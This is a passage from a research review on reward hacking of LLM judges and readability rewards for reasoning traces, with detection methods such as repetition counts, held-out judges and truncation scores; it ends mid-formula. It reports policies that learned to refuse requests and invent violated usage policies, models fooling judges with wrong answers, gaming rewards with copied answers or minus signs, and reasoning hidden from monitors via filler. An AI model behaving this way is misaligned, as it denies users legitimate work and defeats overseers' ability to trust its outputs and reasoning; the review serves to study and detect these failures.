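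In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A judge with 32 billion parameters provided the gold Elo ratings. From its peak to the end of training, the gold rating fell by an average of 60 points with judges that gave only a verdict and 130 points with judges that reasoned first. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 130 points means winning about 68% of comparisons. In one run, the rating peaked at 803 and ended at 501. These figures probably exaggerate the decline a little, because the peak is the highest of several dozen noisy ratings and is therefore partly luck.

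When the policy and the verdict-only judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories at the peak gold rating shared the same opening line. The gold judge compared only two stories at a time, so the rating could keep rising while the policy's stories converged on a template.

The effect of regularization was also less simple than one would expect from a fixed KL budget. Raychev and colleagues varied the strength of the DPO term that keeps the policy near its starting point. In the data they retained, weakening this term by a factor of 50 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122, so within that range the stronger constraint did more harm than good.

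*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) provides the clearest exception to the initial rise. Wang trained small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school word problems. The only reward was a judge's estimate of whether the answer was correct, and the judge had no reference answer. A control run rewarded correct answers instead. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy after 150 training steps, on 200 held-out problems.

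| Source of the reward | Correct answers | Answers the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| Llama-3.2-3B judge | 61% → 44% | 65% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5-3B judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
| Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

The judges accepted more and more answers, but accuracy stayed flat or fell. On a larger set of 500 problems, the control run improved accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, so this policy had room to learn. A smaller policy, with 0.5 billion parameters, showed no clear improvement even in the control run, so its flat accuracy is weaker evidence against the judges.

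The wrong answers that fooled the judges were ordinary, fluent solutions. In one, the policy correctly worked out that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted its total of 31 instead of 41.

Within each model family, the larger judge was harder to fool. Size mattered less across families. In Wang's measurements, three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters came to accept 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected. These runs used no KL penalty, and most pairings had only two to four repetitions, but a larger experiment supports the main point. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a policy of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class quickly learned to exploit a frozen judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and weakening the judge further sped this up.

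### Do the results carry over to readability rewards?

The selection argument applies here better than the fitted curves do. It requires only that one part of the score stops improving while another is still easy to improve. Perplexity is the second kind, because a model can easily lower it by restating what it has already written.

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, larger proxies had a smaller coefficient $b$ because they learned the gold model's preferences better. There is no reason to expect the same improvement from a larger reference model in a perplexity reward. The reward is a fixed formula that is not trained on what readers find clear, and although a larger reference model predicts text more accurately, it also predicts repetition well. The revised law does not help here, because a perplexity reward uses no comparisons. The limit in the law would therefore be zero, yet such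 a reward can clearly discourage garbled text.

A readability judge is closer to the original proxies, because it too is a language model with learned preferences, but developers usually prompt the judge instead of training it on readers' choices. A coarse grading scale may also change the end of the curve, because once every attempt earns full marks, the target might level off instead of falling.

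The outcome reward is a larger departure from the original setting, since neither Gao and colleagues nor Wang's judge-trained policies had a separate check on the answers. A reasoning model with an outcome reward cannot gain from a fluent solution that adds up to 31 when the answer is 41, but it can still gain from a padded solution that reaches 41. Because the outcome reward constrains only the answer, the trace's actual readability should fall before accuracy does. A developer who watched only accuracy and the readability score might see both hold steady or rise throughout the decline.

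The evidence supports predicting that real readability will rise and then fall if training continues long enough and the score can be raised without improving readability. The rise may be short. When many traces are garbled, they differ a lot in real readability, so the reward can select the more readable ones. But if the traces are already clear when training starts, most of the remaining variation may be in padding, and the reward would encourage padding almost immediately. This follows from the selection model, and nobody appears to have tested it on reasoning traces. It suggests that a readability reward would do more good correcting language drift than preventing it.

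The curves show how far the target falls, but not which exploit a policy will find, because restatement, hedging and templates could all produce the same fall. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) takes hacking patterns from earlier research and checks which of them a policy trained against a given judge learns to exploit, so that developers can screen a judge before training begins.

The curves also can't be used to predict where the peak will fall. With the reasoning judges in the experiments by Raychev and colleagues, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy at about step 320, while the smaller ones were still near their best when the records ended at about step 460. All of them trained against a judge of the same size. Gao and colleagues had found that policy size hardly moved the peak, but here the larger policies peaked earlier, so a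 training length that is safe for one model may be too long for a larger one.

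## Can padding be detected from the text alone?

Nobody can yet predict when a readability reward will start to do harm, so developers have to check for padding during training. The easiest checks need only the traces. Counting repeated phrases reliably detects loops, but restatement is harder to detect, and all such counts can miss filler that never repeats itself.

### Repeated phrases and compressibility

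The usual way to find repetition is to slide a window of *n* tokens along the trace and check which sequences, called n-grams, recur. *RATIO* (2026), which studies reasoning models stored at reduced numerical precision, uses windows of four tokens. It counts every window whose exact sequence occurs at least twice, including the first occurrence, and divides by the total number of windows. It treats a share of 80% or more as one sign of a loop.

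Such a threshold only makes sense with the definition it was set for. A trace that states everything twice scores about 100% under this definition, but it would score about 50% if first occurrences didn't count.

Counting repeated four-word sequences works well for detecting outright collapse. *Batch-wise Adaptive Pruning* (2026) compares two ways of skipping half of a model's weights to save computation. With the threshold for degeneracy set at 80% repeated sequences, 96% to 99% of responses were degenerate under one method and 2% to 7% under the other.

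Compression gives a similar measure without any choice of window. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compresses a trace with zlib, a standard compression program, and divides the compressed size by the original size, so a lower ratio means more redundant text. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) compares ways of spoiling traces so that competitors can't train on them. Its ordinary traces had a ratio of 0.382. One spoiling method often produced loops, and its traces had a ratio of 0.220. Another method damaged the traces without repetition, and these had a ratio of 0.509, so they looked less redundant than ordinary reasoning.

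These measures also miss local repetition. If a trace of 10,000 tokens ends in a loop of 2,000, the loop adds only about 20 percentage points to the share of repeated windows, far short of 80%. A program can catch the loop by scoring the trace in sections or by recording the longest repeated span. *LoopGuard* (2026) combines compressibility with a count of distinct tokens, and flags a response only if it runs close to the token limit. That rule suits a model stuck in a loop. But a policy that is also rewarded for the outcome has to finish its answer before the limit, so the rule would usually miss its padding.

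A check for repetition can wrongly flag a long trace as padded, because the longest repeated sequence in any text grows as the text gets longer. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that this growth is faster in human language than in random sequences. Developers should therefore compare traces of similar length.

Repetition measures need a control run without the readability reward. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found in *CLORE* that ordinary GRPO training on mathematics increased the share of repeated 4-grams and 8-grams and the length of the longest repeated span. A rise in repetition during training is therefore weak evidence against a readability reward unless it exceeds the rise in the control run.

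### Overlap with the question

A program can look for restatement by computing the share of the trace's words that also occur in the question. This catches an opening that copies the problem, but it misses paraphrase. To catch a trace that keeps restating its own results, the program must also compare each sentence with the ones before it.

False alarms are common because a solution has to name the quantities it works with. A long question also contains more of the everyday words that any solution uses. The overlap is most informative when a developer compares traces for the same question from before and after training.

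### Wording shared across problems

Some padding looks harmless until many traces are compared. A program can take the first ten words of each trace for several hundred problems and count how often the most common opening appears. It can do the same for later sentences after replacing the numbers with a placeholder.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a case that this check would catch. An automatic optimizer, rewriting a model's prompt to raise a judge's score, made the model start every explanation with the same preamble, full of the judge's preferred vocabulary. But a shared opening is weak evidence by itself, since many reasoning models start most of their traces with the same few words.

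Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, test for templates without searching for particular phrases. They take a batch of questions, such as 64, and compute the probability the policy assigns to each reasoning trace given each question. If the reasoning depends on the question, each trace should be most probable given the question it was written for. If the policy writes templates, that question gives the highest probability only about 1 time in 64.

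They call this failure template collapse. Measures of variety can miss it, because the policy may still write many different traces for each question. Across their tasks, a score based on this matching correlated with final performance at 0.39, while entropy's correlations were slightly negative.

The matching test is poor at detecting restatement, because a trace that copies its question is very easy to match. It can also miss boilerplate, since a few lines of specific arithmetic can identify the question however much filler surrounds them. A per-token version of the score does fall as filler accumulates, but its upper limit falls as any trace gets longer, padded or not. This score takes the log of the ratio between the trace's probability under the right question and its average probability over all 64 questions, then divides by the number of tokens. The ratio can't exceed 64, so a trace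 of $T$ tokens scores at most $\log(64)/T$, which is 0.042 nats for 100 tokens and 0.014 for 300.

### Surprise, token by token

A reference model can also give the negative log-probability, or surprise, of each token. A sound reasoning trace usually alternates between predictable connecting words and less predictable steps. A long run of tokens with surprise near zero suggests copying, stock phrasing or a loop.

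The profile shows loops and gibberish that the average can hide. Suppose 80% of a trace is a loop at 0.1 nats per token and the other 20% is gibberish at 5 nats. The average is 1.08 nats per token, a perplexity of 2.9, which might look normal.

Wuhrmann and colleagues provide a rough baseline for judging whether a predictable run is long. Their highly predictable runs of six tokens or more averaged 12 to 14 tokens, with standard deviations of 11 to 15, so a run of 20 was unremarkable but a run of 100 would have been very unusual. Those figures come from an older model continuing scientific articles, so a developer would need a new baseline for reasoning traces. Algebra will cause false alarms, because each line of a simplification repeats most of the line above.

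Whole-trace perplexity is still useful when compared with a normal range, which a developer could set from traces that people have judged to be sound. A value below the range suggests padding or loops, and a value above it suggests garbled text or language drift, though neither is proof. Wuhrmann and colleagues scored passages without the preceding text and found that even those with the highest perplexity were coherent, and they doubt that high perplexity is a reliable sign of nonsense.

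### The counts on three short traces

How many even numbers are there between 11 and 51? All three of these traces give the right answer, 20.

Padded:

> We need to count the even numbers between 11 and 51. So we need to count the even numbers from 12 to 50. There are 20 even numbers between 11 and 51.

Sound:

> The first even number is 12 and the last is 50. From 12 to 50 is 38, or 19 steps of 2. Counting 12 itself, that makes 20.

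Varied filler:

> An even number is one that 2 divides. Working upwards from just past 11, it helps to be systematic and to keep a careful tally. This gives 20.

The padded trace has 32 words, and 16 of them occur in the question, an overlap of 50%. It has 31 bigrams (pairs of neighbouring words), and 20 of them are distinct.

We assume that a word's surprise is 0.2 nats if it and the word before it have already appeared together in the question or the trace, and 1.5 nats otherwise. In the padded trace, 15 words have the lower value and 17 have the higher one, so the average is (15 × 0.2 + 17 × 1.5) / 32 = 0.89 nats.

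| | Padded | Sound | Varied filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words that occur in the question | 50% | 7% | 11% |
| Distinct bigrams | 65% | 100% | 100% |
| Average surprise (nats per word) | 0.89 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Longest run of cheap words | 6 | 0 | 0 |

All the measures distinguish the sound trace from the padded one, but none distinguishes it from the varied filler, even though the filler contains no counting. A real reference model would rate phrases such as "it helps to be" as more predictable than this crude rule does, so the filler's true average would probably be lower. But much sound reasoning also contains predictable phrases.

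### A second judge kept out of training

A second language model can judge the text by its meaning, as long as its scores are never used in the reward. If the training judge's score keeps rising and this held-out judge's score doesn't, the policy is probably exploiting the training judge.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded answers to a separate set of questions. Claude cost about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it only for these checks.

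Both scores rose at first. Around step 240, Claude's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 points to as much as 44.

The size of the gap means little, because one judge may be stricter. A constant difference in strictness moves a curve up or down, but it can't make one curve fall while the other rises. The held-out judge's errors could still change as the policy's style changes, for instance by scoring a new layout lower. Yang and colleagues therefore also read the late answers, which were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists.

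Both scores can also rise by different amounts, which suggests a mixture of real improvement and exploitation. *SeekJudge* (2026), which trains agents to operate computers, measures the mixture by subtracting the rise in an independent pass rate from the rise in the judge's pass rate. With one judge, the judge's pass rate rose by 30.1 points and the independent rate by 5.1, so 25.0 points were unconfirmed. With the paper's own judge, only 4.2 points were unconfirmed. The independent rate came from fixed rules that checked whether the agent had completed its task. No such rules exist for readability, so the held-out judge needs checking against human readers.

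That check should use fresh examples. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 software directories used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

### When both judges make the same mistakes

If both judges overrate padding, their scores rise together and the gap stays narrow. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they estimate the equivalent number of independent judges as

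$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho}.$$

Five open models, each used with two prompts, gave ten judgments that had a correlation of 0.21 and provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judgments. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much information as 1.4 independent judgments.

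Choosing a judge from another company may therefore help less than expected. The evidence is divided, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer. It also found more among accurate models, as did *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Hossain and colleagues found much less overlap between leading models and small open ones, with a correlation of about 0.07. A small open model would be a more independent but less accurate check on a leading one.

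*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* reports the clearest case of a held-out judge failing. Its policies learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request violated, and then call the refusal appropriate. The held-out judge, gpt-oss-120b, gave these responses high scores. That judge was not very independent, because the training judge had learned from its reasoning. But GPT-4.1, which played no part in training, also preferred such responses to Gemini 2.0 Flash's in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons. A person who read ten of these responses would have noticed the pattern, and comparing wording across problems might have revealed it too.

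Two judges can also share a fault because they have the same prompt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic grading, describes a training run in which a strong judge did not become more likely to credit criteria wrongly. But judges that weren't given the list of criteria preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. A held-out readability judge should therefore have a different prompt as well as a different model. It could be told to list the sentences that a reader doesn't need.

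### CLORE's measure of illegible text

Wu and colleagues designed *CLORE* to remove low-quality text from reasoning. During training, a small model edits correct traces, deleting repetition, garbled passages and unnecessary work after the solution. The policy then learns from the edited versions.

To check the result, the researchers gave three judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) the problem and the response. Each judge estimated what percentage of the response was illegible or irrelevant to the task, and the researchers averaged the three estimates. The prompt lists corrupted text, unrelated digressions, nonsensical manipulation of symbols, garbled mixtures of languages and steps impossible to interpret. The researchers also told the judges to ignore whether the answer was correct and to return only a number.

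Models trained on correct answers alone still produced some illegible text, and adding *CLORE* reduced it with every training method tested. It also reduced repetition and the share of text that came after the model had reached its answer. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, adding *CLORE* to GRPO shortened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's responses from 1,012 to 631 tokens and raised accuracy from 32.5% to 38.3%. On AMC 2023, another set of competition problems, accuracy fell from 76.5% to 73.4%.

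The prompt is better at detecting language drift than padding. Fluent restatement is legible and relates to the problem, so the padded trace about even numbers would probably score close to 0%. Averaging three judges would not change that, because all three follow the same definition. The share of text that comes after the answer is a more direct measure of padding, but it misses padding before the answer and counts useful checking as padding.

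### Why a count cannot settle the matter

Careful reasoning involves repetition. A person who checks a calculation writes the same numbers again, and a proof by induction uses much the same phrases every time. *DeLoop* (2026) similarly found that when software agents could see their full history, near-duplicate actions were more common in tasks they solved than in tasks they failed. It therefore counts only exact repetition as a loop.

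Removing everything that looks redundant can also hide useful evidence. In one example from Wu and colleagues, the model reached the correct answer, 6, and then ran a check in Python, which returned "False" because of rounding. It spent about 2,000 characters trying to find out why. The editing model deleted all of this, cutting the trace by 62%. The result is easier to read, but a monitor can no longer see that the model had reason to doubt its answer.

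Any of these checks becomes another proxy once it is added to the reward. A policy can avoid every repeated 4-gram by changing one word in four, and it can reduce overlap with the question by using synonyms. Ginart and colleagues saw a simple version of this when they penalized tokens that appeared often during generation. The model repeated one token until the penalty grew too large, then switched to repeating another. This happened without training, and a policy that learns from thousands of attempts has far more opportunity to find such substitutes.

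Keeping a check out of the reward reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. If a developer reruns training with new settings until the model passes a held-out judge, or keeps whichever version that judge scores highest, the developer is also selecting for the judge's mistakes. The pressure is much weaker than in reinforcement learning, but it grows with the number of versions the developer tries.

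## How can one tell whether polished text did the reasoning?

A reasoning trace can pass every check on its text even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Researchers test for this by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes.

### How a right answer can come with an idle trace

A language model produces each token with one run through its network, called a forward pass. One pass is enough to answer simple questions, such as 7 × 8, although a reasoning model often writes something first. A model can also work towards an answer in its activations (the numbers computed inside the network) while writing about something else.

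In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to predict the final answer of DeepSeek's R1 from the model's activations. In one example, R1 had to choose the meaning of "New World Order" from four options. The classifier was over 90% confident before R1 had written any reasoning. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the classifier's confidence stayed the same.

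If a model's answer doesn't depend on its reasoning trace, the trace's wording has no effect on the outcome reward, so only the readability reward shapes the text. The trace could become a textbook solution or a string of stock phrases without changing accuracy.

### Leftovers, and filler that may do some work

Useless text can also arise without a readability reward. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt more probable, including sentences that had no effect on the answer. Suppose a model at first has to write out a sum digit by digit and later learns to do it in one pass. The digits may stay in its traces because an outcome reward doesn't penalize them. Researchers call this vestigial reasoning. It doesn't hide anything, but a monitor could mistake it for the cause of the answer. Removing either vestigial reasoning or padding should leave the answer unchanged, so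 a developer needs a control run to tell them apart.

Filler tokens carry no meaning, but they can still help the model because each one gives it another position at which to compute something that later tokens can use. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, found that these tokens improved performance on problems whose parts can be solved in parallel, but only in models trained specifically to use them.

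Some newer models benefit without special training. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, told 13 models to answer immediately, after showing them ten solved examples. In half of the tests, the numbers from 1 to 100 stood between each question and its answer. The sequence was the same every time, so it contained no information about any particular question. These are the results for five of the models, on problems with five to seven nested operations and on products of four-digit numbers:

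| Model | Nested arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on nested arithmetic, but that figure is less reliable because the researchers could not insert the filler themselves through its interface. The result may therefore depend partly on which responses contained filler.

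It is unclear how much of the benefit of filler tokens comes from computation about the question. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), a DeepSeek model's accuracy on one addition task rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens, but only when the filler came after the question. This fits the idea of hidden computation, because a model cannot process a question that comes later in the text. But in one multiplication test, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler positions from using anything that came before them. Qwen3-235B still benefited from the filler, so the benefit in that test did not come from computation about the question.

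Claude Opus 4.5 also received a second instruction, to reply "N/A" whenever the product was odd. It did so in 33.5% of the relevant cases without filler and 44.5% with it, and it was no less accurate on the other products. Filler can therefore support an aim that isn't visible in the model's output. But the extra computation was small, since a product is odd only when both numbers are odd. With two harder rules, filler made no significant difference.

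Baherwani and colleagues did not test ordinary reasoning text as filler, so it is unclear whether padding helps a model in this way. If it does, deleting it could lower accuracy even though its words add nothing to the solution. A developer could check by replacing the padding with unrelated text of the same length. If accuracy holds, any benefit came from the padding's length rather than its words.

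### Cutting the trace short

The most direct test is to stop the model partway through its reasoning and make it answer. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, turned this into a score that they call TRACE, for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation. It has no connection with the argument score of the same name. The procedure has five steps:

1. Cut the trace after a set share of its length.
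2. Add the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer immediately.
3. Sample several answers (five, for mathematics) and average their rewards.
4. Repeat with longer and longer portions of the trace, and plot the average reward against the portion kept.
5. Calculate the area under the curve.

An area close to 1 means that the model could already earn the reward with very little of its trace.

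Wang and colleagues tried to detect models that exploit a flaw in the reward while writing normal-looking reasoning. In one experiment, they disguised the correct answer to each mathematics problem as the problem's ID number. The models learned to copy it and wrote plausible solutions to go with it. In another, any negative number earned the reward. Some models then wrote a sound solution and put a minus sign in front of the result. Truncating the reasoning exposed these models because their early answers were negative too.

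The researchers flagged a response if it scored above the average for the same model before training. They measured success by F1, which combines the share of flags that were right with the share of cheating responses that were caught, with a maximum of 1. For a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the disguised answers, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the traces levelled off near 0.7. On a coding task with a similar flaw, TRACE scored 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored below 0.1. Trace length did not separate honest models from cheating ones.

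*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* uses similar cuts for a measure called Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. It tracks the model's own final answer, whether or not that answer earns a reward. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives to this answer after the first $k$ of the trace's $T$ tokens, and let $p_T$ be the probability after the whole trace. Then

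$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}(p_k,\,p_T).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. Here each distribution has only two outcomes, the final answer or some other answer, so

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=H\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right)-\frac{H(p)+H(q)}{2},\qquad H(p)=-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p).$$

It is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. An idle trace has a CIR near 0 because none of the cuts makes much difference.

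### A worked example of truncation

Suppose a model answers two questions correctly and gives each answer a probability of 0.96 after the full trace. The first trace is padding around an answer the model already had. The second contains a calculation the model needed, and before any reasoning the model gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.10. The last two columns show the effect of doubling the second trace's length with padding at the end or at the beginning. The probabilities are invented.

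| Portion of trace kept | Padded, idle | Working | Working, padding at end | Working, padding at start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 40% | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Average (approximate TRACE score) | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| CIR (nats) | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

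If only a correct answer is rewarded, the expected reward at each cut equals the probability in the table. For the working trace cut at 20%, the divergence between 0.10 and 0.96 is 0.44. The divergences at the other four cuts are 0.39, 0.21, 0.01 and 0, and the average of all five is 0.21.

Both measures easily separate the idle trace from the working one, but they also depend on where the padding is. Padding at the end makes the trace look more idle because most of the cuts then fall after the calculation, while padding at the start makes it look less idle because the answer comes later. The calculation is the same in all three versions, so a developer who sees CIR rise during training should check whether the model has simply started restating the question at greater length.

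Wang and colleagues note that excessive reasoning after a model has settled on an answer would inflate their score. They suggest comparing the trained model with the original one on questions with no loophole. They also observed that models relied less on their traces after training on multiple-choice questions and similar puzzles, where a model can guess.

Truncating a trace also makes the input unusual, which may itself change the answer. In a training run by Baherwani and colleagues, Qwen3-235B wrote two traces in a row, one for each of two questions. A monitor penalised anything in the first trace that bore on the second question, and the first trace became vacuous. Removing it still lowered accuracy on the second question from 96.5% to 94.4%, but replacing it with a single random token restored the full accuracy, so its content didn't matter. Part of the fall in accuracy when Jose cut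 QwQ's traces could have a similar cause.

### How early the answer appears

On R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Boppana and colleagues compared forced answers with the classifier that reads activations and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the trace so far and reported the model's answer only if the text had indicated one. If forced answers and the classifier find the answer long before Gemini does, the model had it well before its text indicated it. The researchers call such reasoning performative.

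The amount of this they found depended on the questions. On MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, the classifier and the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, and the text-only reader caught up later. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together. They summarised this as the difference between how fast the classifier's and the reader's accuracy rose. A difference near 0 suggests that the text and the answer developed together. For R1 it was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions some of that model's reasoning seems to have come after the answer.

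The same question can also be easy for one model and hard for another. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, the classifier started near chance on MMLU-Redux and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace. A readability reward would therefore be least constrained when large models answer easy questions. A developer who tests whether traces contribute to the answer should include questions that the model usually gets wrong without reasoning.

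The rest of a trace can still change the answer after the classifier becomes confident. In one question about Python 3, the classifier at first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 went through the options. Stopping there would have kept the wrong answer, because at step 38 R1 identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the classifier switched to another answer.

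Boppana and colleagues also had Gemini mark the points where R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux traces, the classifier was at least 90% confident throughout. These turns made up 2.0% of steps in those traces and 4.5% in the rest. They did not consistently come before or after changes in the classifier's prediction. The difference in frequency makes words like "wait" weak evidence that a model is undecided. They could become less reliable if a readability judge rewards visible self-checking, because a policy could then earn reward by writing them even when it is confident.

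### Whether the text is enough for someone else

Truncation shows whether the model used its trace, but a model can depend on a trace that nobody else could follow. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* pairs CIR with a second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR). A program first deletes every exact copy of the final answer from the trace. A verifier (GPT-4o-mini) then follows the remaining text to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

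SR would probably rank the octagon traces from earlier differently than a readability score would. With the 20 removed, the terse trace ends in "28 − 8 =", which a verifier can complete with or without the question, so the trace should pass. The hedged trace should fail because a verifier probably needs to see the question to work out the missing number of sides.

A trace can easily pass by restating the question, because the verifier then has the question both times. The researchers therefore built a stricter version that also removes paraphrases of the question. Either version can miss gaps, since a capable verifier may fill in a step that the trace leaves out.

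### What outcome training did to both measures

*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, in its main experiment, trained Qwen2.5-3B separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics problem, using GRPO and a reward for the answer only. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model's answer hardly depended on the trace. Scores that began low mostly stayed low.

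In a companion run with Llama 3.2-3B, the trace for a number puzzle called futoshiki shrank to the words "reasoning process here". The model had copied them from the instructions that showed where its reasoning should go.

To check that low scores meant the reasoning traces weren't contributing to the answers, the researchers trained the model again on the same tasks without letting it reason. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model that answered directly was about 5 points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, the model that reasoned was 18 points more accurate.

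Outcome training does not always have this effect. When accuracy rose by more than 50 points, CIR and SR usually rose too. On the hardest level of MATH, a collection of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. The researchers think the model had to reason better to learn to solve these problems, whereas it could often learn to solve the puzzles without relying on its written reasoning.

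They then tried two remedies. The first was to fine-tune the model, before reinforcement learning, on a few traces written by OpenAI's o3-mini as if for a student. They used eight tasks on which both measures had been close to 0, and they trained only on the reasoning, leaving out the answers. The scores after the reinforcement learning that followed are approximate:

| Example traces | Final CIR | Final SR |
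|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Even a couple of examples made a difference to SR, which suggests that the model could already write usable steps and needed little help to do so.

The second remedy was to add SR or CIR to the outcome reward. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other, and final accuracy stayed about the same. SR also rose in its stricter form, so the model was not just learning to repeat the question. GPT-4o-mini classified more of the traces as containing concrete steps and explicit calculations. But their wording varied less than after training on o3-mini's examples, which could be an early sign of templates. The rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model almost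 never succeeded to begin with.

These results are encouraging, but they come from small models and short tasks, and the cost of the verifier limited the SR experiment to one run. The worked example also shows how a policy could raise CIR by putting padding before its calculation. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, CIR correlated with trace length (0.7), although longer traces may contain more real work. The researchers removed restated questions when they checked SR, but not when they calculated CIR. Wang and colleagues expect a similar problem with TRACE. They think a model penalised for high scores during training would learn to cheat only after completing its trace, but they have not tested this.

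### Whether a weaker model can finish the work

Transfer utility, which Roytburg and colleagues proposed, also relies on another model, but that model has to continue the reasoning instead of reading off an answer. Their experiment, described earlier, used Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B as the weak models, and each could write up to 1,024 more tokens after a partial trace. The score is the weak models' average accuracy over cuts at every third sentence. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only problems that all the reasoning models had answered correctly.

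A trace that stated the answer in its first sentence would score very well on this test. Roytburg and colleagues therefore recalculated the scores using only the parts before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of the reasoning models stayed much the same (an average correlation of 0.84). They also recorded where in the trace the weak model first succeeded. The help is more evenly spread if this happens at many different points, whereas a trace where it nearly always happens at one point probably has all of its useful content there.

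In a test on mathematics problems, a larger model planted errors in the traces and Phi-3-Mini tried to find them. Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility. Across the reasoning models, the correlation between transfer utility and the share of Phi-3-Mini's alarms that were correct was 0.90. On graduate-level science, the relation disappeared once the researchers accounted for length, probably because the weak models didn't know enough science to check the facts.

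Transfer utility detects padding poorly, because longer traces tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.68). It also doesn't measure whether the model that wrote the trace used it to reach the answer. A model that had computed the answer before writing the trace could still write an excellent explanation and get a perfect score.

### Which steps changed the outcome

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measure the effect of single steps. They stop the model just before a step and let it finish the problem 50 times, counting how often it reaches the final answer of the original trace. They do the same just after the step. The difference is the step's advantage,

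$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s),$$

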